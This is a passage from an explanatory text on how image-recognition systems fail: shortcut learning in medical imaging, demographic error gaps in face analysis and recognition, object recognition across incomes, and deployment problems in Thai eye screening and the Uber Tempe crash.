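If 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, AUCs of 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without would average 0.91, not the reported 0.87, so the published figures are not quite consistent. A lower share of drains may partly explain the difference. In the NIH test images that Pedersen and colleagues used, 1,692 of 2,665 collapsed lungs (63%) had a drain, which would give an average of 0.88, although the two studies may not have tested on the same images.

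### Subgroups hidden without a shortcut

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for a label that covers several kinds of case that nobody has recorded separately. A model can do badly on one kind without using any shortcut. The hip-fracture model from Adelaide, which had kept its high score on matched patients, is an example. It found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 cervical ones, which are in a less common position. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the total but more than half of the roughly 12 that the model missed.

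Bad labels can have a similar effect. In a collection of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", a network had an AUC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images showing metal implants and 0.76 for those showing degenerative joint disease. The original labels had marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal. The researchers thought that the gap in performance would matter little to patients, because degenerative disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding. The danger of such a gap therefore depends on what happens to the patients whom the model misses, and can't be judged from its size.

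### Ink on the skin

Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler, Fink and colleagues tested how such marks affected a skin-cancer classifier that regulators had already approved as a medical device for the European market. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 images taken through a skin microscope.

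The researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas without ink, marked the skin around them and photographed them again. They also cropped the images by hand to remove the ink. The counts in the table were calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Images of the same 130 lesions | Melanomas found | Moles wrongly flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
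| Marked with ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Cropped to the lesion | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the number of false alarms. Each lesion was tested with and without ink, so differences between patients cannot explain the change. This result is therefore stronger evidence about the effect of a particular cue than the comparison of patients with and without drains.

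The AUC fell by only 0.047 because the ink raised the scores of moles and melanomas alike. Most melanomas still ranked above most moles, but many moles now scored above the threshold for flagging a lesion. In practice, doctors mark only some lesions. If they marked mostly melanomas, a test set collected in the same way could give the classifier a higher AUC for relying on the ink.

Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink may have been more common around melanomas in the training images. The cropped images produced 14 fewer false alarms than the unmarked ones, so cropping did more than undo the effect of the ink. Something else around the lesions may have misled the classifier, or it may have worked better when the lesion filled the frame. The researchers advise doctors not to mark the skin before taking pictures for such a classifier. This doesn't require retraining the classifier, though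 their evidence comes from 130 lesions and one product.

A marking is less likely to mislead a network when it is equally common under both labels. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a network that separates two stages of melanoma, and its developers kept the images that had ink markings. All the lesions needed surgery, so the ink probably revealed less about the stage. The researchers still saw a theoretical risk that doctors had been more likely to outline the thicker melanomas.

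People often cite rulers as another example. Doctors may place one beside a worrying lesion to record its size. In 2018, the developers of a Stanford skin-cancer classifier remarked that it seemed more likely to call a lesion malignant when the picture included a ruler. They mentioned this in passing, and gave no error rates or photographs of the same lesion with and without the ruler. Winkler's figures are for ink and don't show how much a ruler would matter.

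### Finding a cue that nobody has recorded

Researchers can have an expert divide the test images into subgroups and score the model on each. This worked for the hip fractures, but an expert can label only the subgroups they think of, and new treatments can create others later. Small subgroups also give imprecise scores. Two more misses among the 38 subtle fractures would have lowered sensitivity by five percentage points.

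Oakden-Rayner found the drain problem by examining the network's mistakes. This method doesn't need a list of subgroups in advance, but someone has to recognise what the missed cases have in common, and a rare subgroup may produce too few mistakes to show a pattern.

A program can do some of this sorting. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped X-rays of collapsed lungs by how similar the network's internal features were for each image. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in a group with few errors and in 17% of the images in a group with many. An expert comparing these groups would almost certainly notice the difference. The same method failed on the limb X-rays, where degenerative disease appeared in 12% of the group with many errors and 8% of the group with few.

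#### Heatmaps

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced a model's answer. The kind Winkler and colleagues used shows how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. The paired photographs had already shown that the ink affected the model's answers, and the heatmaps also linked it to the false alarms.

Without such a test, heatmaps are easy to misread. A drain usually lies in the part of the chest where the air has collected, so a bright patch there could mean that the model had detected either the drain or the air. Some cues have no clear location. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) points out that networks can tell a patient's sex from chest X-rays and brain scans in ways that people cannot see.

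A model's diagnosis may not depend on a mark even when the model clearly attends to it. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) studied vision transformers, a newer type of network that divides a picture into patches and uses components called attention heads to determine how much weight each patch gets. In a network trained on ImageNet, one head concentrated on the top-left corner, where hospitals often print text, in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. After further training on X-rays, it still did so in 121 of those 123.

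The researchers then switched off this head in a network that diagnosed chest X-rays. The diagnosis changed in 4.9% of the images where the head had focused on the corner and in 5.2% of the others. Switching off two more heads changed about 10% of the diagnoses, again with no significant difference between the groups. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network also stores the information about the text elsewhere. But the result would be the same if the text had never affected the diagnosis. The researchers painted out the text to see how the head's attention changed. Checking whether the diagnoses changed too would have helped to decide between these explanations.

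#### Changing the cue

Adding or removing a cue is the most direct test, but someone has to suspect the cue first, and the edit can also introduce a new cue. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi covered the corner text with a plain grey square, the head's attention to that corner increased because the square stood out. They had to fill the area with realistic texture instead.

Drains are harder to remove for a comparison image than ink. Researchers cannot take out a patient's drain just for an X-ray, and painting it out of the image may leave traces or damage the picture of the lung behind it. Painting a drain into an X-ray of a healthy chest is easier, but it only tests whether drains cause false alarms, not how well the model finds a collapsed lung when there is no drain.

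### Drains in newer models

MedCLIP is a CLIP-style model trained on chest X-rays and text from radiology reports. Pedersen and colleagues kept its image network fixed and trained 17 small classifiers, called probes, on the output of successive stages. Each probe shows what a simple classifier can predict from that stage's output. On the NIH images, the final probe detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.839 overall, 0.840 for X-rays with drains and 0.812 for those without.

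The gap of 0.028 is probably not comparable with the earlier gap of 0.17, because Pedersen's team appears to have divided the X-rays without a collapsed lung by drain as well. In that case, each comparison is between two patients with drains or two without, so the drain can't help the model tell them apart. A model that relied only on drains would score 0.5 in both groups and show no gap. To measure the harm to untreated patients, researchers also need to compare the model's scores for them with its scores for people who have a drain but no collapsed lung.

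The probes gave more indirect evidence of a shortcut. Their confidence rose sharply only in the last few stages, as it had in an earlier study of networks trained on images with artificial red squares. Drains are small and local like those squares, so this is consistent with the model using drains. But confidence also rose for collapsed lungs without drains, so signs of the disease itself may only become available in the late stages.

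Pedersen and colleagues also found that the probes were overconfident. The disease was less common than the predicted probabilities implied, so a doctor who trusted those probabilities would be misled even if the AUC was good.

The drain labels define the subgroups in this test, so errors in them make the subgroup scores less reliable. People without medical training had labelled drains in the X-rays that showed collapsed lungs, and a network had labelled the rest. When the researchers checked five images, they found small drains in three that the network had labelled "no drain", though five images are too few to estimate an error rate. They also found an X-ray of a skull, labelled with lung diseases, in a Spanish collection of chest X-rays.

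### Which remedies held up

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several ways of training a network not to use a known cue. Disentanglement divides the network's internal summary of an image into one part for the disease and another for the cue. Training then minimises

classification loss + λ × statistical dependence between the two parts,

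where λ sets how heavily the dependence counts. The methods differ in how they measure dependence. Two of the measures, distance correlation and mutual information, are zero only when the parts are independent. An adversarial method uses a single summary instead, and trains the network to keep a second classifier from identifying the cue.

In one test, the networks had to detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert images, and the cue was the patient's sex. The researchers selected the training images so that 95% followed the same link between sex and disease. They then tested the networks on images with no such link and on images with the link reversed. The table gives the AUCs.

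| Training method | No link | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Rebalancing, or showing the network the rare combinations of sex and disease more often, achieved nearly all of the improvement by itself. Adding distance correlation raised the AUC for the reversed link by only 0.01, less than the variation of about 0.04 or 0.05 between training runs of each method. Without rebalancing, distance correlation hardly helped, while mutual information worked but needed many more training steps.

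Disentanglement seemed to add more in a second test, in which the researchers applied an artificial filter to eye scans as the cue. With the link reversed, the AUC was 0.74 for ordinary training, 0.90 for rebalancing and 0.98 for rebalancing with distance correlation. Rebalancing alone also gave less consistent results, varying by 0.09 between runs. On this evidence, rebalancing is worth trying first, with distance correlation as an addition rather than a replacement.

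All these methods require labels for the cue, and neither medical test involved chest drains. Rebalancing for drains would also require enough X-rays of untreated collapsed lungs, or the network might memorise the few it was trained on.

Another approach is to find the image regions that mislead a trained model and reduce their influence. Achara and colleagues compared heatmaps from the suspect network, a network trained to recognise the cue and a network trained on balanced data. They looked for regions that influenced both of the first two networks more than expected from the balanced network. They ranked regions across a whole test set, so the result didn't depend on someone's interpretation of a few striking pictures. As they made the suspect network's training data more balanced, its agreement with the cue network fell, as it should if the method detects shortcuts.

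Reducing the weight of those regions helped a great deal with photographs of faces, where the label was hair colour and the cue was gender. One network's worst-group accuracy rose from 20.8% to 74.8%, and another's from 17.2% to 38.0%. On chest X-rays, where the cue was sex, one network improved only from 25.9% to 30.3% and the other fell from 34.6% to 33.4%. Achara and colleagues think that signs of sex are spread across a chest X-ray and that fluid doesn't always appear in the same place, so there is no single region whose weight could be reduced. A drain covers a smaller area, but its position varies between patients, and the method assumes that the images line up.

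Scoring a model separately on each subgroup can stop a hospital from using it on patients for whom it works badly, though it does not repair the model. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to evaluate each relevant subgroup and keep the records needed to identify it, and describes such evaluation as an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. For collapsed lungs, the most useful record would be when doctors inserted the drain, because developers could then test a model only on X-rays taken before treatment.

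## Errors concentrated in some groups of people and some countries

A classifier's overall error rate is the average of its error rates in different groups, with each group counting in proportion to its size:

overall error = sum over all groups of (the group's share of the test set × the error rate in that group).

Suppose a classifier gets 30% of the pictures wrong in a group that makes up 5% of the test set, and 1% wrong in the rest. Its overall error is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 1%, or 2.45%. The small group accounts for 61% of the mistakes, yet a classifier with an error rate of 2.5% in every group would have a worse overall score.

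A low overall error rate rules out a high error rate in a large group, but not in a small one. If a classifier gets 2.45% of all pictures wrong, its error rate on a group with half of the pictures can't exceed 4.9%, even if every mistake falls in that group. The rate could reach 49% on a group with 5% of the pictures, and 100% on a group with 2%.

Averages can hide high error rates for women with dark skin, people born in certain countries and low-income families, as they did for collapsed lungs without a chest drain.

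### Guessing gender from a face

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial services that guess whether a face is male or female. This task differs from face recognition, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person.

Women with dark skin made up only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 7.4% in Adience, another existing collection of faces. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore gathered the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, all countries with a high proportion of women in parliament. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, on a six-point scale that doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers called the first three types "lighter" and the other three "darker". They labelled people as male or female from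 their names, titles and appearance, because the services offered only those two answers.

In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The table shows the percentage of each group that each service misclassified.

| Group | Share of portraits | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
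| Darker men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

For darker-skinned women, the error rates of Face++ and IBM were closer to the 50% expected from random guessing than to zero.

The overall scores depended heavily on the mix of people. Multiplying Microsoft's four error rates by the groups' shares gives its overall error of 6.3%. With the same four error rates but the mix of people in IJB-A, where 59.4% were lighter men, Microsoft's overall error would have been only 2.2%, and IBM's would have been 5.1% instead of 12.1%. (The published rates for Face++ give 9.2% rather than 10.0%, so at least one of them must be slightly wrong.)

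Poor photographs could have caused some of the errors. Cameras' default settings often suit lighter skin, and the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent pose and lighting and included people with many skin types. Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this group and nobody else. Only 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, so the lack of errors among them is weak evidence on its own, but it matches the results for the whole collection.

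The South African result makes picture quality an unlikely explanation, but it does not prove that skin colour itself caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that darker skin may accompany face shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the training pictures. Hairstyle could be one such difference. None of the companies had disclosed its training data. Researchers could test the effect of skin colour by changing only the skin tone in the same portraits and running them through the systems again.

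### What the audit changed

The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, about two months before publication. IBM released a new version of its service after 66 days, and Microsoft and Face++ released theirs after about 190 days. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, and both stressed the importance of training data.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same portraits through the companies' updated services in August 2018. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% at Face++ and from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM. Overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so the companies had not achieved this by making more mistakes elsewhere. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. Amazon's service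 misclassified 31.4% of the darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, similar to the other three companies' rates before that audit.

This pattern suggests that naming the companies helped. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these portraits in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The second test also reused the portraits from the first. The researchers had not given the companies the portraits, but the paper described the collection in enough detail for them to rebuild it. New faces would have been a better test of whether the services had improved in general.

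IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker women in its own test, about a fifth of the rate in the independent test. IBM counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%, whereas the auditors counted every answer. Leaving out the less certain answers removes many of the errors, and the software's confidence scores were lowest for darker women. Customers also need to know how many people in each group got no answer to judge such a figure.

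### Telling people apart

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), studied recognition itself in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*. They complained that people had widely cited studies of gender guessing as evidence about recognition, which those studies had not tested.

A face recognition program uses a neural network to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, then calculates a similarity score for two lists. If the score reaches a threshold, the program treats the photographs as showing the same person. A false match occurs when photographs of two different people score at or above the threshold, and a false non-match occurs when two photographs of the same person score below it.

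The harm from an error depends on how the system is used. If a phone fails to recognise its owner, the owner can just try again, but a false match unlocks the phone for somebody else. At a border, a false match with a person on a list of deportees could get an innocent traveller detained.

Grother and colleagues tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were police mugshots, portraits from immigration and visa applications, and pictures taken quickly at border crossings. Each algorithm applied a single threshold to everyone, as most systems in use do.

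The rate of false matches often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. In the application portraits, the rate was generally highest for people born in East Africa, West Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and the rate was also higher for children and old people.

False non-match rates usually differed between groups by less than a factor of three. They varied more between algorithms, from below 0.5% to above 10%.

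In the mugshots, Black people had the lowest rate of false non-matches of any group, but more false matches than white people. This would happen if an algorithm tended to give higher similarity scores to any two photographs of Black people, whether or not they showed the same person, because more pairs of both kinds would then pass a fixed threshold. The researchers caution that the false non-match result might instead reflect differences in the time between photographs, because faces change with age.

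In the border pictures, by contrast, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had more false non-matches than others. Border staff take these pictures quickly and in poor conditions, whereas the police have a standard set-up for mugshots. *FRTE Demographics*, NIST's web page on its continuing tests, explains that underexposing dark skin raises the rate of false non-matches, as does a camera at the wrong height for very tall or short people. Better photography can reduce false non-matches, but false matches between similar faces occur even in excellent pictures.

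Training data may explain part of the difference in false matches. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces, perhaps because the developers trained them on more East Asian faces. These low rates also suggest that East Asian faces are not inherently harder to tell apart. NIST did not retrain any algorithms, so its study could not confirm the cause.

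A few algorithms already showed no detectable difference between groups in their false-match rates when NIST had them search a database of faces for a match. They included one from the French company Idemia and one from NEC. The NEC algorithm was also, on many measures, the most accurate that NIST had tested. The finding covers only false matches in searches, and most algorithms still showed differences, so a buyer has to check the particular algorithm.

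A test that pairs people at random can miss these differences, because two random people usually differ in age, sex or origin and therefore look quite different. Grother and colleagues cite a government study in which the false-match rate of a leading commercial algorithm was about 100 times higher for pairs of the same age, sex and race than for random pairs. An impostor would choose somebody who looked similar, so random pairs make a system appear more secure than it is.

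### NIST's figures for 2025 and 2026

Face recognition has become much more accurate since 2019, but false-match rates still differ by country of birth. Grother's talk *Face Recognition* (June 2026) showed results for a recent algorithm from the company Innovatrics. NIST had set the algorithm's threshold for a nominal false-match rate of 3 in 100,000 and compared photographs of men aged 20 to 35. The algorithm wrongly matched two different men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons. The rate was about once in 1,550 for two men born in Ghana and once in 1,600 for two men born in Vietnam, both roughly 15 times the rate for Poland.

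These figures describe one algorithm. NIST's table, updated in March 2025, lists each algorithm's highest and lowest false-match rates across groups defined by sex, age and region of birth, and the ratio between the two rates. Buyers can use it to compare algorithms.

Even a low rate of false matches can produce many of them in a large search. Suppose police search a database of 100,000 men for someone of the same age and origin who isn't in it. If the software compares his photograph with each of theirs in turn, it should produce about 4 false matches at the Polish rate of one in 24,000 and about 65 at the Ghanaian rate of one in 1,550. Some search algorithms work differently, so NIST says they need separate tests.

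Raising the threshold would reduce false matches for everyone but cause more false non-matches. With very accurate algorithms this increase may be small, because two photographs of the same person usually score well above the threshold. Grother lists very poor pictures, long gaps between photographs, injuries and children's faces among the main causes of the remaining errors.

### Household objects in rich and poor homes

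Error rates are also unequal for pictures without people. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested whether services that label objects work equally well in different homes. It used Dollar Street, a collection of pictures by photographers who visited 264 homes in 54 countries and recorded each family's income, adjusted for local prices. The researchers removed abstract labels such as "most loved item", which left 20,455 pictures with 117 labels, including soap, stoves and toothbrushes.

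The study tested services from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and a network whose first guess was correct for 78.8% of ImageNet images. Human judges decided whether any of each system's top five labels for a picture matched the object.

All six systems did worse in poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for families with less than $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500. On average, it was also about 15 points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. The Facebook researchers found a similar pattern across countries in one of the company's own systems.

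The comparison by income is more reliable than the figures for single countries. Each income band had about 2,400 pictures, but each country had only about five homes on average, so one family's belongings could noticeably change a country's result. DeVries and colleagues also repeated the comparison with pictures from India alone, and accuracy still tended to rise with income. Income therefore seems to matter apart from the country a family lives in.

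#### Why the systems did worse

Everyday objects can look different from home to home. All six systems gave "food" as their first label for a picture of soap from Nepal, and Microsoft's other labels included "cheese" and "bread". A picture from a British home showed soap in a bottle by a sink, and IBM's labels for it included "soap dispenser". The setting can differ too. A family without a bathroom keeps its toothbrushes somewhere else, so a network that had learned to recognise toothbrushes partly from basins and tiles would lose those cues.

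*Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) compared Dollar Street objects in more detail. Nappies in low-income and high-income homes differed most in colour, shape and texture, while kitchen sinks differed most in shape, pose and background. These comparisons don't prove which difference caused a particular mistake, but they suggest that correcting for the background alone would not be enough.

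Training collections contained few pictures from many of the places where these objects are common. DeVries and colleagues looked up the locations of Flickr pictures in ImageNet and two other large collections. Africa, India, China and South-East Asia had a far smaller share of the pictures than of the world's population.

Searching in English contributes to this imbalance because it tends to miss pictures tagged in other languages. Flickr searches for "wedding" and "spices" also returned clearly different pictures in English and in Hindi. A developer who collects pictures by searching for "wedding" in English may therefore train a classifier mainly on one culture's weddings.

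Some of the gap comes from how Dollar Street defines its labels. It sometimes labels an object by its use, so "refrigerator" can mean a pot that a poor family uses to keep food cool. A system that labels it "pot" is right but gets no credit. The judges all lived in the United States and may have missed some correct labels, although the researchers thought this had little effect. Labelling problems can't easily explain the bar of soap, but they mean the true gap in recognition may be smaller than 10 points.

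DeVries and colleagues suggested training networks on more pictures from neglected regions and with labels in several languages, but they tested neither remedy. They doubted these steps would be enough, and thought networks would also need to learn new kinds of object from only a few examples.

### A thermometer labelled as a gun

In April 2020, when officials in many countries were checking travellers' temperatures, the public learned that Google's image-labelling service had mistaken a thermometer for a gun. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results*, the service at first labelled a picture of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer "gun" and a similar picture of a light-skinned person "electronic device".

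These were different photographs, so something other than skin color could have changed the label. In a follow-up test on a single picture, lightening the hand with an overlay was enough to remove the label "gun".

One picture can't show how often the service mistakes harmless objects for guns, or whether it does so more often when the person holding them has dark skin. An overlay also changes the contrast between the hand and the object and covers the skin's texture, so skin colour may not have caused the mistake even in this picture.

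Google said that objects were mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones and that it had found "no evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone". It did not publish the supporting data. Agathe Balayn, who was studying bias in automated systems at Delft University of Technology, tried several pictures and thought the error might reflect inaccuracy rather than statistical bias. She said nobody could call the system biased without more rigorous testing.

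A proper measurement would need hundreds of photographs of people with different skin types holding the same objects in the same light, and a count of "gun" labels for each group. The results would matter most for software that detects weapons. Deborah Raji, who co-wrote the second audit of the gender services, told AlgorithmWatch that American schools, concert halls and supermarkets were using such software and that it could have the same flaw.

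### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, outside his home in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times that June that the case had begun with a false match. The Michigan State Police had searched a database of photographs using a still from the shop's security video, and the results included Williams's driving-licence picture. A detective then showed that picture and five others to a security contractor, who picked out Williams but had seen the thief only in the same video. The police held Williams for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

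The software wrongly listed Williams, who was innocent, as a likely match. The still was dark and grainy, and poor pictures can produce high similarity scores between different people, as Grother showed with an extremely small image. NIST found that many algorithms falsely match Black people more often, but a single false match isn't enough to establish whether Williams's race contributed.

This kind of search also normally produces wrong candidates. Grother and colleagues explain that investigators often set the threshold to zero, so the software returns a fixed number of candidates, such as 50, whether or not the right person is in the database. If he isn't, every candidate is wrong. A person then has to decide whether anyone on the list is the suspect, and Grother and colleagues note that people vary in this skill and are often poor at it.

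The Detroit police decided to arrest Williams, although the document the State Police had sent them said that the result was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. Williams's lawyers said that nobody had asked him for an alibi first. The line-up added little evidence, because the software had selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in the video, and the contractor then chose the picture that looked most like the man in that same video. An innocent man who looked like the thief could easily have been selected both times. Checking where Williams was during the theft would have provided evidence that did not depend on his face.

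In 2024 Detroit paid Williams $300,000 to settle his lawsuit. The city also agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result or on a line-up that directly followed one.

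## Failures when recognition became one step of a larger task

In the ImageNet competition, the organisers supplied the pictures and each network only had to return up to five labels. In a product, somebody has to take the picture and may do it badly, so the software has to check whether it is good enough to use. Software that follows a moving object also has to combine labels from many moments. A person or another program then acts on the result, for example by sending a patient to a hospital or applying a car's brakes.

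A classifier that is usually right can still cause a bad decision at any of these steps. This happened in Thai clinics, where Google began testing an eye-screening system in 2018, and in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018.

### An expert-level score on readable pictures

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It can cause blindness if nobody catches it early, so health services try to photograph the retinas of people with diabetes regularly. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) described a Google system for reading these photographs. They took networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on 128,175 retinal images graded by 54 eye doctors.

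The system had to pick out disease serious enough for closer follow-up. Its AUC was 0.991 on images from American screening sites and 0.990 on images from three French hospitals. At the setting meant for screening, it caught 97.5% of the American images with such disease and correctly cleared 93.4% of those without it. Google's team later called its accuracy "human specialist level".

These scores covered only images that most of the doctors grading them considered fully readable. That excluded 1,158 of the 9,946 American images (11.6%) but only three of the 1,748 French ones. The researchers also published a result for the American images that counted an unreadable image as a reason to refer the patient. The AUC was then 0.974, and specificity at the screening setting fell to 84.0%.

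Based on the published percentages, the system would flag about 14% of the readable images, but about 32% of all images if unreadable ones were counted as referrals. A health service that used the main result to plan its appointments would have fewer than half as many as it needed.

### Refused images in Thai clinics

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. The results typically came back within one to two weeks, according to *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), though MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reported waits of up to ten weeks. Google's system was supposed to answer in under ten minutes.

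Over eight months, Emma Beede, a researcher at Google, and her colleagues visited 11 clinics in two provinces, where they observed and interviewed nurses using the system. The software rejected more than a fifth of the images from these clinics because they fell below its quality threshold. MIT Technology Review attributed this to poor lighting and the pace of work, since nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that lighting varied between clinics and that blurs or dark areas could hide parts of the eye needed for a definite result.

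When software refuses a fifth of the images, more than a fifth of the patients can be affected. If a nurse takes one picture of each eye and the software refuses 20% of pictures independently, 36% of patients (1 − 0.8²) will have at least one picture refused. The share will be closer to 20% if the same problem, such as a badly lit room, spoils both of a patient's pictures.

Under the original rules, if the system rejected a patient's image, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected image showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing images.

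Slow internet connections caused another delay, because the system had to upload each image for processing. One nurse said her patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours. Processing an image with the model took up a small part of the patient's wait.

Nurses also saw benefits. Many could recognise an abnormal eye but not judge how severe the disease was, and some complained that doctors dismissed their readings. They hoped to learn from the system and use its results to back up their own readings. The system also let them refer patients with a positive result sooner. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

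### When refusing is the right answer

Refusing an unreadable picture can be the right decision. A careful doctor would do the same, because a guess could send home somebody who is losing their sight. Whether the refusal helps the patient depends on what happens next.

Let q be the probability that a patient with a poor picture has serious disease, M the harm of wrongly sending such a patient home, and D the cost of a refusal to the patient and the clinic. If the only alternative is to clear the patient, refusing is better when qM is greater than D, or

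q > D / M.

If missing the disease is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary trip to a specialist, the software should refuse whenever q, the chance that the patient has serious disease, is above 2%. When a picture reveals nothing and 8% of patients have serious disease, the software should refuse, even though 92 of every 100 patients refused will travel unnecessarily. But if enough of the retina is visible to bring q down to 1%, the patient should go home.

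A fixed threshold for image quality ignores how much a refused image burdens the patient. It may work well where a specialist is down the corridor and badly where the specialist is a day's journey away. The Thai study reduced this burden by changing its rules so that eye specialists reviewed refused images, together with the patient's records, before anybody had to travel. Beede reports that this cut unnecessary travel and missed work. The change didn't require altering the network, but it used some of the specialists' time that the system was meant to save.

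A system that refuses the hardest pictures gets a higher accuracy score because it is measured only on the rest, so a clinic needs to know the refusal rate too. IBM's own test raised accuracy in the same way, by counting only confident answers.

### Good accuracy in the same clinics

The later Thai results were good. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022) covered 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening retinopathy. It found 91.4% of these cases, while the specialists who checked the images found 84.8%, and its specificity was about the same as theirs (95.4% and 95.5%).

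Judging by the dates, the two papers appear to describe the same trial. Beede's team did its fieldwork alongside a study of the system's accuracy in clinics, so the accuracy results probably don't reflect later fixes by Google to the problems reported in 2020. The papers measured different things, so the network could be as accurate as a specialist while the clinics struggled with dark rooms, slow uploads and refused pictures.

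The trial also had safeguards that a busy clinic might lack. A regional specialist checked every image, and the research team had changed the rule on refusals. Even so, 31.5% of the patients received a referral. The reasons included unreadable images and poor eyesight as well as disease, so the figure measures how much work the system passed on to specialists rather than its rate of false alarms.

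Little seems to have been published on refusals and waiting times in Thai clinics since the trial ended, so it is unclear whether the system now saves specialists' time in routine screening, or how often patients still travel because of a bad picture.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. Uber's experimental software was driving the car, a Volvo, while an operator sat in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019).

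The car's software combined data from eleven cameras for watching the road, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the later labels came from the lidar. She becomes visible in the camera recordings only about two seconds before the impact, but investigators who visited the road at night found that visibility was considerably better than in the video.

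The software had therefore detected her early enough, but it did not work out what she was or where she was going.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the left lane |
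| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

### How a new label erased the path

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its label. It usually predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

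Without those positions, it could not tell how fast Herzberg was moving or in which direction. The simplest prediction for an object moving steadily is

position in t seconds = current position + velocity × t,

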